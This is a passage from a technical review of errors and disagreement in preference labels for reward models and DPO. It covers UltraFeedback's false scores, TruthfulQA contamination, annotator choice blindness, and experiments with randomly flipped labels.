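Changing the chosen response also doesn't always reverse a label. If A is ranked above C in Zephyr's data and B above D in Notus's, a model can learn both preferences. The two datasets directly contradict each other only if A is ranked above B in one and B above A in the other. Argilla picked the rejected response at random from the other three, as was done for Zephyr, so when the chosen response changed, the chance of such a reversal was about 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine. Only about 6% of all prompts would then have the same pair with opposite labels.

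The tests may also have missed a difference. GPT-4 judged both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval compares each response with one from text-davinci-003, an old model that Zephyr already beat nine times out of ten. It ranks Zephyr above GPT-3.5-turbo, although Tunstall and colleagues found Zephyr much worse than proprietary models at mathematics and coding. A model that had learned bad behavior from 3% of its comparisons might show it only on unusual prompts, such as those where one of the original models had given no answer.

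Cui and colleagues made a similar comparison with reward models. They trained one on average ratings and another on overall scores, in both cases adding about 410,000 comparisons from other datasets. They then measured pairwise accuracy on four sets of human judgments:

| Test set | Average ratings | Overall scores |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful (part of HH-RLHF) | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI Summarization | 74.0% | 73.0% |
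| Stanford SHP | 73.7% | 73.6% |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.2% | 62.0% |

The only clear difference was on WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers to questions. The added data contained examples similar to those in the other three tests but none similar to WebGPT's, so it may have hidden any weakness in UltraFeedback's labels on those three.

Cui and colleagues suggest that rating each quality separately is more precise, and that seeing four responses together makes GPT-4 more consistent. They recommend both practices. The false 10s could be a third reason, if they were still in the overall scores used for this experiment. The loss function would have made them worse, because it demands a larger reward margin when the two scores are further apart:

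L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − m)

Here m is the gap between the two scores, rescaled to be at most 1. When the reward model scores both responses equally, the gradient is 0.50 if m is close to 0 and 0.73 if m is 1. A false 10 paired with a low-scoring response would therefore push the reward model in the wrong direction, with a gradient almost 50% larger than that from a pair with nearly equal scores.

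Neither comparison isolates the effect of the bug. Doing so would require a third version of the data that keeps the overall scores and corrects only the false 10s. Argilla planned to test whether critique scores or ratings work better once the errors are gone.

### Test questions in the training data

Zephyr's lead on TruthfulQA is hard to interpret, because UltraFeedback uses all of that test's questions as prompts. Cui and colleagues included them to make the dataset better at teaching truthfulness, and because TruthfulQA supplies reference answers, which help GPT-4 judge whether a response is as confident as it should be. DPO on these comparisons therefore trains a model to give answers that score well on TruthfulQA, using the test's own questions.

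Cui and colleagues checked UltraFeedback for overlap with the three chat tests they used. They searched for matching runs of 13 words and removed 48 examples. They did not check other tests thoroughly, and they advised developers to do so before using the data.

After training Notus, Argilla learned from researchers at AllenAI, a non-profit research institute, that the data contained TruthfulQA prompts. It warned that the TruthfulQA scores of Notus and Zephyr were probably inaccurate. A later version of its dataset, listed in Argilla's *preference datasets for dpo*, leaves those prompts out. Other models trained on the earlier data may have the same problem, and YodelJudo pointed this out to the makers of one of them in *TruthfulQA contamination*.

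The leak differs from the false 10s because the labels on these comparisons may all be correct. The more accurate the labels are, the more they inflate the test score.

### Checking five datasets with a reward model

Argilla found the false 10s because each score came with a written critique. Most preference datasets have no critiques, so Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked the labels with FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. They used it to score the chosen and rejected responses in five open datasets and counted how often the chosen response scored higher.

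In four of the datasets (UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, ORPO and TuluDPO), the reward model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels. TuluDPO shares many examples with UltraFeedback, so these are not four independent results. Agreement was higher for the fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easier to recognize than a slightly less helpful explanation.

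Djuhera and colleagues call the other 20% to 30% misaligned, but these figures, like the 63% agreement for HH-RLHF, are compatible with very different rates of label error. If agreement is 75%, every label could be right and the reward model right 75% of the time. If the reward model's mistakes are independent of the label errors, the reward model could also be right 85% of the time, with about 14% of the labels flipped. Near-ties would lower agreement too. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some choices were arbitrary or between nearly identical responses, and in HelpSteer most of the differences in reward were close to zero.

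They then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from all five. They kept a comparison only if its prompt was clear, well written and not very easy, and the reward model preferred the chosen response and gave it a fairly high score. Removing duplicates left 170,000 comparisons. This first version did worse than TuluDPO on coding and on following explicit instructions, so they added 17,000 comparisons in mathematics and code and 3,000 that involved reasoning or requests for information.

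The table shows average scores on 14 benchmarks for two models after DPO:

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| TuluDPO (about 270,000 comparisons) | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, first version (170,000) | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, final version (190,000) | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The final version also gave the best average for each of six other models, with leads over TuluDPO of 1.1 to 1.9 points. Getting a better result with 30% less data is useful, but removing suspect labels may not be the main cause of the improvement. The first version already dropped every comparison whose label conflicted with the reward model's scores, yet it beat TuluDPO by only 0.2 points on Llama and 0.9 on Qwen, and did slightly worse on two of the smaller models. Most of the improvement on Llama, and more than half on Qwen, came from the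 last 20,000 comparisons, which changed the mix of tasks. Djuhera and colleagues also report that filtering by reward alone was not enough.

They also chose those additions after seeing which benchmarks the first version did badly on, then tested the final version on the same benchmarks. This probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new tests.

UltraMix's largest gain over TuluDPO on Llama was on TruthfulQA, where the model scored 63.3% instead of 56.8%. If UltraMix kept the leaked questions, some of that gain may come from memorization. Without TruthfulQA, UltraMix's average lead on Llama falls from 2.1 to 1.7 points, so the leak cannot explain most of the lead. TruthfulQA scores can also rise without a leak. Training Llama on Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only code, raised its score from 46.8% to 56.2%, while UltraFeedback raised it only to 50.3%.

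## Whether disagreement between annotators counts as error

The false 10s in UltraFeedback were clearly errors, because they contradicted GPT-4's own critiques. Most disputed labels are harder to classify. When one annotator prefers a short answer and another prefers a long one, one of them may have missed that the other response is better, in which case a developer should find and correct the wrong label. The two annotators may also want different things, in which case there is nothing to correct. Some researchers add a third possibility, that neither annotator had a settled preference and either might choose differently if asked again later.

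### How a 60/40 split looks in training

The training loss cannot distinguish between these cases. Suppose 60% of annotators choose response A over response B. The reward model's average loss on their labels is

L(m) = −0.6 log σ(m) − 0.4 log σ(−m)

where m is the score of A minus the score of B. The loss is smallest when σ(m) = 0.6, which gives m = log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Only the share of labels for each response appears in the formula. The result is therefore the same if 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, or if everyone prefers A and random flips strike 40% of the labels. It is also the same if 20% firmly prefer A and the other 80% pick at random.

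Whether labels for the less popular response are mistakes or real preferences matters a great deal for the language model's users. Under the formula behind DPO, the best model multiplies the starting model's odds of A over B by exp(m/β), where m is the difference in reward between them. If 60% of labels favor A, m is about 0.41. If β is 0.1 and the two responses start out equally probable, A becomes about 58 times as probable as B, so when the model gives one of the two, it gives A about 98% of the time. That is the right outcome if the labels for B were mistakes, but if 40% of people really prefer B, they almost never get it.

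*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, training on comparisons follows the majority preference on each pair. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out that standard methods, including DPO, assume a single set of preferences although users differ, so it is unclear whether the resulting models satisfy users even on average.

### Six sources of unreliable labels

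Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, investigated why some labels in HH-RLHF are unreliable. They drew 160 comparisons at random, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data. Three members of their lab who knew the dataset well relabelled each comparison and recorded their reasons. They could choose either response, "both are good" or "both are bad", and the majority choice became the new label.

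The majority of the three annotators preferred the rejected response in 25% of the pairs and called both responses bad in another 25%. All three gave different answers in fewer than 5%. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The researchers then read the notes on the problem pairs and grouped the reasons into six sources:

| Source | Example | Low-agreement pairs | "Both are bad" pairs |
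|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling mistake | A user who likes the idea of board games for a date asks for other ideas. The chosen response offers to invent a board game, while the rejected one suggests dancing, a hike or cooking together. | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question, little context | A user wants more places to visit in San Diego. One response suggests Legoland and the zoo, the other shopping and craft beer. | 28% | 0% |
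| Different criteria | A user wants a program that reads books aloud. One response asks about budget and format, the other names some products. | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | A user new to a city wants to meet people. Neither response helps much, but a lenient annotator might accept one of them. | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful advice in both | A user asks whether to rob a neighbour's house late at night, and both responses discuss how. | 0% | 39% |
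| False or irrelevant content in both | Neither response understands a joke about why Six was afraid of Seven. | 4% | 36% |

The low-agreement column seems to give only limited support to the second reading. Subjectivity, criteria and thresholds account for 94% of it and mistakes for only 2%, but it covers pairs on which the three lab members disagreed with one another. Careful readers agree about clear mistakes, so most mistakes should be among the 25% of pairs where the majority preferred the rejected response, and the breakdown leaves those out.

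The categories also overlap more than the table shows. In the San Diego example, the chosen response recommends the zoo, which the assistant had already suggested. In the books example, the chosen response asks about the format just after the user said most of the books are in EPUB. Someone who noticed these faults could reasonably call both labels mistakes.

### When neither response is any good

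The pairs with two bad responses fit neither of the first two readings. Two annotators may agree that nobody should help with a burglary and still give opposite labels, because HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had no way to reject both responses. Yeh and colleagues think crowdworkers in this position chose at random or relied on unimportant details.

Reversing the label would not help, because it would only train the model to prefer the other piece of burglary advice. A reward model also cannot learn from such a pair that both responses are bad, because its loss depends only on the difference between their scores. Chehbouni and colleagues found this problem in the harmlessness data, where many of the chosen responses were harmful.

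The researchers recommend giving annotators the two extra options. An ordinary tie option would be less useful because it would record that the responses were equally good, but not whether either was acceptable.

### Differences in taste

The strongest case for the second reading comes from datasets in which several people labelled each pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a set of 10,000 comparisons each labelled by four annotators. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

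The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, for example, one response had 356 words and the other 53. Factual errors and other faults in the responses contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The first reading fits some of these cases, where an annotator overlooked a fault, but in other cases the annotator may have seen the fault and cared less about it.

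Reward models trained in the usual way largely fail to reflect such divisions in their scores. One model was trained on HelpSteer2 scores that combined the annotators' ratings. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points on a five-point scale when annotators agreed, and by 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Zhang and colleagues identified divided pairs better with a model that learned from every individual label and predicted a range of scores for each response.

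However, the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses. A large difference in length is a plausible reason for two annotators to disagree, but it does not show that either would make the same choice again.

### Differences in criteria

Disagreement over criteria also affects datasets without human annotators. A widely used version of UltraFeedback reduces GPT-4's ratings to one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. *Helpful or Safe?* tested what this label represents by scoring 500 random pairs with three reward models. Two general-purpose models matched 73.0% and 74.6% of the labels, while the third, which scores only safety, matched 45.2%.

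A developer who cared only about safety might consider more than half of the labels wrong, while one who wanted general quality might reject only about a quarter. The paper interprets the labels as reflecting a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety, but the evidence that the two actually conflict is fairly weak. A scorer unrelated to the labels would agree with about 250 of the 500, and the safety scorer agreed with 226, only slightly fewer than expected by chance (p = 0.033). Many of the prompts probably raise no safety issue, and the safety scores may mean little on those. A sample of prompts where safety matters would be a better test.

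### Whether there is a preference to record

Wu (2026) tested the third reading in *Aligning to Illusions*, using a psychological method for studying choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has switched the outcome of your choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After half of their choices, they saw the response they had picked on a new page and were asked to explain why they had picked it. Four times per person, the page showed the other response without telling them.

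Participants did not point out the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 participants never pointed one out. One participant chose a response that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% is not an error rate for labels, because in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the responses and the first click counts. The page also showed only one response, so participants had to remember the other. Some noticed more than they reported. Wu found signs of awareness in 40% of participants, and nine people who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

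Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, offer stronger evidence that people can notice a swap without mentioning it. They swapped photographs and faces in two experiments with 64 people and measured the participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not the person said anything. The researchers conclude that people often notice a swap but hesitate to mention it.

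More direct evidence comes from people who rated the same response more than once. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which people rated responses from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for identical responses differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

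The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers with no opinion behind them. In another 14, they think the person formed an opinion on the spot. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. These cases don't show how common unstable ratings are, because the researchers picked them for being inconsistent.

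### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The ratings come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. Because they rated single prompts, the figure is not direct evidence about comparisons between responses.

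The figure also looks too high. In the simulation behind it, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on each prompt. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters instead of from everyone, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published number probably comes from adding the two counts, which gives 28, or 18.7%.

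The measure of consistency is questionable too. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so PluriHarms compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied in random selections of that person's ratings. But the prompts deliberately range from harmless to dangerous. Someone who gives a low score to an academic question about self-harm and a high score to a request for methods may count as less consistent than someone who gives both a high score. Keeping the "consistent" raters may therefore partly select people who react to the topic, which could help explain why they rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average.

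A simpler check used three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. A person's ratings of the two versions were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. Most judgments were fairly stable, although one person gave 100 and 0 to two versions of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

PluriHarms treats disagreement as a sign of different values. Traits such as education and experience of online abuse predicted people's ratings, but they explained only about 2% of the variation, or 7% with combinations of traits included. Safety models predicted raters' judgments better when adapted to each rater, which suggests that some differences between people are stable even if their backgrounds don't explain them.

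### What repeated labels could reveal

Asking the same person twice would help to separate the three readings. Let pᵢ be the probability that person i chooses A each time, and p̄ the average over everyone. If the two choices are independent, then

agreement between two people = p̄² + (1 − p̄)²

agreement of a person with themselves = average of pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)²

The second quantity exceeds the first by exactly twice the variance of pᵢ. If people agree with themselves much more than with one another, they have stable differences. In the example with a 60/40 split, the three explanations give the following rates:

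| Source of the 60/40 split | Two people agree | One person agrees twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A, and 40% of labels flip at random | 52% | 52% |
| 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B | 52% | 100% |
| 20% firmly prefer A and 80% choose at random | 52% | 60% |

Few studies of preferences have asked the same people to judge the same pairs twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The prompts were their own past questions to ChatGPT, so they should have been good judges of what they wanted.

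If these people had fixed preferences and made independent mistakes, 68% agreement would imply an error rate of 20%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The true rate of reversals may be lower, because people could also answer "about the same" the second time, which would count as a change. The estimate is also rough because it comes from only ten people.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found stable differences between people who rated how similar two responses were. Each rater gave nearly the same rating when a pair came back later in the opposite order, but raters disagreed with one another, especially about meaning. However, judging similarity may produce steadier answers than choosing a favourite.

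Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that having annotators label 5% of the items again would add only $250 to a $5,000 project, although measuring one annotator's consistency takes at least 15 to 20 repeats. But repeats reveal only labels that change. An annotator who miscalculates an average as 12.67 may choose the answer that gives 12.67 every time, and will look as consistent as someone who always prefers short answers. A developer needs a reference answer or the annotator's reasons to distinguish the error from the preference.

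## How reward models respond to flipped labels

Labels from an annotator who might choose differently a week later contain a lot of random error. This error may do a reward model little harm, because the model learns from thousands of similar comparisons and the errors partly cancel out. Several experiments support this view, but most of them measure pairwise accuracy, which depends only on which response scores higher. Pairwise accuracy can stay the same while the scores themselves become less reliable.

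### Why random flips average out

As shown earlier, if people would prefer response A to response B with probability p, random flips at a rate ε change A's win rate in the data to (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). Call this rate q. The formula can be rearranged as

q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

When ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so the response that people prefer still ranks higher. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows, relatedly, that a reward model that closely matches the order in noisy labels will, with high probability, also match the true order, even if its probabilities are wrong.

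The margin does shrink. With enough data, a reward model learns a margin of log[q/(1 − q)]. If the true margin is 2, then p is 0.88. With ε = 0.2, q is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.73, and the learned margin is only about 1. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| True margin | True win rate | Learned margin, ε = 0.2 | Learned margin, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
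| 5 | 0.99 | 1.36 | 0.40 |

Flipping a fraction ε of the preference labels multiplies small reward margins by about 1 − 2ε. Large margins shrink proportionally much more, because no response can win more than 1 − ε of the labels. With 20% flips, the learned margin cannot exceed 1.39, so the reward model learns similar margins for clear and overwhelming advantages.

A smaller lead also takes more data to detect. When two responses are close, the win rate over n comparisons has a standard error of about 1/(2√n). The lead (1 − 2ε)(p − ½) must be a few times larger than this to be distinguished from a tie, so n must grow roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Compared with unflipped labels, this requires 1.6 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. The increase is steeper for clear pairs because flips also make their labels more variable, but those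 pairs need few comparisons to begin with.

Most datasets have only one label for each pair, so the averaging has to happen across similar pairs. It works only to the extent that the reward model generalizes from one pair to another.

### Experiments with random flips

Shen and colleagues flipped labels at random in four datasets and trained four reward models on each. One of the datasets, LMSYS, comes from a website where visitors vote between the answers of two chatbots. The table shows how much of its peak accuracy each model kept when 30% of the labels were flipped:

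| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that flips have no real effect until they reach 30% to 40% of the labels. However, the losses look small when expressed as a share of peak accuracy, because guessing already gives an accuracy of 50%. If a model's accuracy peaked at 70%, keeping 95% of that leaves it at 66.5%, so it loses about a sixth of its lead over guessing. Keeping 78.9% leaves it at about 55%, so it loses about three quarters of that lead. The chat version of Llama 2 kept far more of its accuracy on HH-RLHF, but Meta had already trained it on part of that dataset.

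As the derivation predicts, the models' probabilities drifted towards 0.5 instead of reversing. The drift was faster for HH-RLHF and LMSYS than for the other two datasets. Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF may have contained more noise to begin with. Flips also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For UltraFeedback, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086 with 30% flips. This benefit is limited, since a model that gave every response a 50% chance of winning would have no gap.

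Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, ran a similar test on HelpSteer2's seven-level comparisons. They replaced some labels with a level drawn at random and trained a Llama-3.1-8B reward model to predict the level. A random level reverses the preference only three times in seven and records a tie one time in seven, so the share of reversed labels is much lower than the share replaced. RewardBench and RM-Bench are two standard tests of reward models:

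| Labels replaced | Labels reversed (approximate) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The model still learned a good deal when three quarters of its labels were replaced with random ones. But replacing half the labels reversed only about 21% of them, and the model still lost almost nine points on RewardBench, so it tolerated errors less well than the replacement rate suggests. HelpSteer2 is also small, so there are fewer comparisons over which errors can average out. Differences of a few points may be due to chance, since the score on RewardBench's reasoning questions was higher with three quarters of the labels replaced (72.4%) than with half replaced (61.9%).

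Afsharrad and colleagues also moved labels up or down by one level. The model scored 84.6% on RewardBench even when they moved every label. This test contained no flips, though, because a one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but never into the opposite one.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested noisy labels on a much larger dataset. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human annotators and had it label 300,000 comparisons. In one version, the response with the higher score always won. In the other, the researchers drew the winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of the labels came out differently. They trained small reward models on up to M comparisons, used them to pick the best of many responses to new prompts, and had the large model score the results. In both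 versions, the largest gain they could reach grew roughly as

a + b√(log M)

where a and b are constants. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation with noiseless labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels need more comparisons before the pattern becomes clear.

These figures measure how well the curve fits, not how high it is, so they don't show how much the noise reduced quality. The noise was also the most favourable kind, because the Bradley-Terry loss already assumes that the better response sometimes loses, with exactly the probabilities used here. These flips therefore do not shrink the margins. A dataset in which a third of the labels are mistakes on top of this ordinary variation would be much worse.

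The slow growth of the curve may help explain why reward models are so robust to random flips. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, 300,000 comparisons with 30% flips are about as informative as 48,000 without them, but this reduction lowers √(log M) only from 3.55 to 3.28. Most of the benefit of a large preference dataset seems to come from its first few tens of thousands of comparisons.

### What pairwise accuracy misses

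Wu's study of choice blindness found that people often fail to report a swapped choice. Wu also trained reward models based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) on HH-RLHF, with 10% to 50% of the labels flipped at random. Curves fitted to the results put the point at which the average reward margin on the test set halved at 16.3% flipped labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With 50% flipped, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance level.

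Wu takes this as evidence that developers can miss serious damage if they check only accuracy. But a smaller margin may be harmless, because in both reinforcement learning and DPO the best language model depends on the reward divided by β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If every margin shrinks by half, a developer can halve β and get the same result.

When flipped labels shrink the margins between a reward model's scores, its scoring errors may not shrink with them, and the model can then misrank responses more often. Suppose one response should score 2 points higher than another, and the error in the model's estimate of that gap has a standard deviation of 1. The model will rank the worse response first about 2% of the time. If flips reduce the gap to 1 point and the error stays the same, it will do so about 16% of the time.

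In Wu's results, flipping 10% of the labels changed which response DeBERTa preferred in 11.3% of the test comparisons, though accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. About 6% of the comparisons must therefore have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. With 30% of the labels flipped, the preferred response changed in 20.4% of comparisons. Some of these changes would probably also occur between two models trained on the same labels, because training is partly random.

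The correlation between a response's score and its length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. Wu reports a larger rise, from 0.16 to 0.39 at 50% flips, but the first figure is an ordinary correlation and the second is a rank correlation. The ordinary correlation at 50% is 0.15. Still, the rank correlation suggests that a reward model trained on labels with no information can rank responses by a superficial feature instead of at random.

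Statistical tests can detect flipped labels by comparing the reward model with one trained on the original labels, but a developer whose only labels already contain errors has no such model. With this comparison, a test on individual verdicts detected the flips 64% of the time when 10% of labels were flipped, and every time when 20% were.

### Picking the best of many responses

A reward model's errors matter more when it selects from many responses, because the top score may go to a response that the model overrates. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model select the one it scored highest. With the original labels, the chosen responses scored 0.335 points higher than random ones. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%. Models trained on flipped labels still gave their chosen responses higher scores as the number of responses grew,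 so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement.

Wu scored every reward model's choices against those of the model trained on the unaltered labels, so no other model could have scored higher than that one. Even an equally good model would have scored lower, which probably exaggerates the early part of the decline. The flips were also added to HH-RLHF labels that already contained errors, which Wu puts at 10% to 15% and which the reference model may have learned. The fall to chance accuracy at 50% is more certain, but it is expected, because labels flipped half the time contain no information.

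*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a better reference, a separate reward model with 7 billion parameters that labelled pairs of responses to Alpaca instructions and later judged the results. The researchers trained small reward models on the original labels and on a version with 25% of the labels flipped, then used them to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. The original labels were all correct by the reference model's standard, so any difference in the results came from the flipped labels.

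The experiment tested for over-optimization, in which further selection raises the reward model's score while true quality falls. Averaging the scores of five reward models prevented this when the labels were correct, but not when 25% of them were flipped. Two more cautious methods prevented it in both cases. One takes the lowest of the five scores, and the other subtracts a penalty when the five disagree. Using five reward models instead of one improved the final result by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with flipped ones.

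The five models were trained on the same data, including the same flipped labels, and differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. Combining them helped much more after the flips, so part of the damage must have varied between training runs. The rest was common to all five, which would explain why averaging was not enough. These results suggest that a reward model trained with 25% random flips is still useful, but that developers should not trust its highest scores.

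### When the flip rate depends on the comparison

All of this tolerance depends on where the flips fall. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, give a formula for flip rates that vary by example. They apply it to single responses that users mark as good or bad. If μ(x) is the chance that a good response x gets a bad mark, and ν(x) is the chance of the opposite mistake, then

P(marked good | x) = ν(x) + [1 − μ(x) − ν(x)] · P(good | x)

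For comparisons, a flip is equally likely whichever response is listed first, so one rate ε(x) can replace both μ(x) and ν(x). This gives the earlier formula with a separate flip rate for each comparison. The ranking of two responses is preserved only if the flip rate for that pair is below one half, and an average flip rate below one half across the dataset doesn't ensure this for every pair.

Unequal flip rates can make a reward model rank responses in the wrong order, even when every rate is below one half. Suppose response A is better than response C by a margin of 2, but the comparison is hard to judge and annotators flip 40% of the labels. Response B is better than C by only 0.5, and annotators flip none of those labels. The reward model learns a margin over C of 0.31 for A and 0.50 for B. If nobody has compared A with B directly, the model will rank B higher, although A is better by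 1.5.

Wu tested flips that depend on the comparison by reversing either the 30% of pairs with the lowest margins or the 30% with the highest. Reversing the low-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the high-margin pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa's preferred response changed in 40% of test comparisons after the low-margin flips and 23% after the high-margin flips. If this is right, flips do the most harm in low-margin pairs, where annotators are most likely to make them.

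But the finding is hard to reconcile with the loss function. A close pair has a win rate near one half, so reversing its label only changes 0.52 to 0.48, while reversing a clear pair changes 0.95 to 0.05. A flipped label on a clear pair also has a larger gradient, because the model assigns that label a low probability. Close pairs supply most of the learning signal, as Wu suggests, only while the labels on the clear pairs are correct.

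The result also seems to conflict with an experiment by Wang and colleagues on the same dataset. Their reward model learned better when they reversed the 20% of comparisons with the lowest average margins, most of which were negative. If Wu ranked pairs in the same way, many of the reversals should have helped. If the ranking ignored the sign of the margin, most of them should have made little difference. Wu's result therefore needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

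The argument that reward models tolerate flipped labels is strongest for errors caused by ordinary inattention and for close calls in which labelers still choose the better response more than half the time. Aouad and colleagues' noisy labels were of the second kind, since the flip rate rose towards one half for close pairs but never passed it. For both kinds, more data helps, and a flip rate of 20% or 30% may be acceptable if the dataset is large.

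This tolerance for flipped labels does not extend to a bias that many annotators share. In the earlier example of hurried annotators who favor long answers, the overall flip rate is only 6%, far below the rates that Shen and colleagues' models withstood. Yet when a short, good answer is compared with a long, poor one, annotators prefer the good answer only 46% of the time.

Pairwise accuracy would not reveal the problem if the same annotators had labelled the test set. On these comparisons, a model that always preferred the long, poor answer would score 54%, higher than the 46% for a model that always preferred the good answer. Wu, like Shen and colleagues, did not flip the test labels, so accuracy in their experiments could at least show the effect of the added flips.

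## How direct preference optimization responds to flipped labels

DPO uses the same logistic loss as a reward model, so random flips should largely average out in DPO too. But DPO also changes what the model writes, and a model can still rank most pairs correctly after its own answers have gotten worse.

### Why flipped pairs pull hardest

For one comparison, the gradient of the DPO loss is

∇L_DPO = −β σ(−h) [∇ log π(y_c | x) − ∇ log π(y_r | x)]

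The bracketed term is the direction that makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The factor σ(−h) determines how strongly the comparison affects the update. It starts at 0.5, falls towards 0 as the model shifts towards the labelled preference, and rises towards 1 as the model shifts away from it.

Suppose the model has learned to favour the better of two responses by a margin of 2. A correct label gives h = 2 and a weight of σ(−2) = 0.12, while a flipped label gives h = −2 and a weight of 0.88, more than seven times as large. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn in *ROPO* that DPO can amplify wrong labels in this way, since the model's disagreement with a label may be a sign that the label is wrong. Several of the modified losses that *PORT* (2026) lists are meant to limit this effect.

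The large weight also lets correct labels fix the model's own mistakes. Over many similar comparisons with 20% of labels flipped, the pulls of the correct and flipped labels balance at a margin of 1.39, the same ceiling as for a reward model. At a margin of 2, the flipped labels would pull with a combined weight of 0.18 and the correct ones with 0.10, so training would bring the margin back down without reversing the preference.

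### The penalty and the number of passes

The constant β determines how much the language model must change to reach a given margin h. When β is 0.1, the odds between the two responses must change by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, to reach a margin of 2. When β is 0.5, the factor is e⁴, or about 55. A small β therefore allows much larger changes before the weights on the correct labels shrink.

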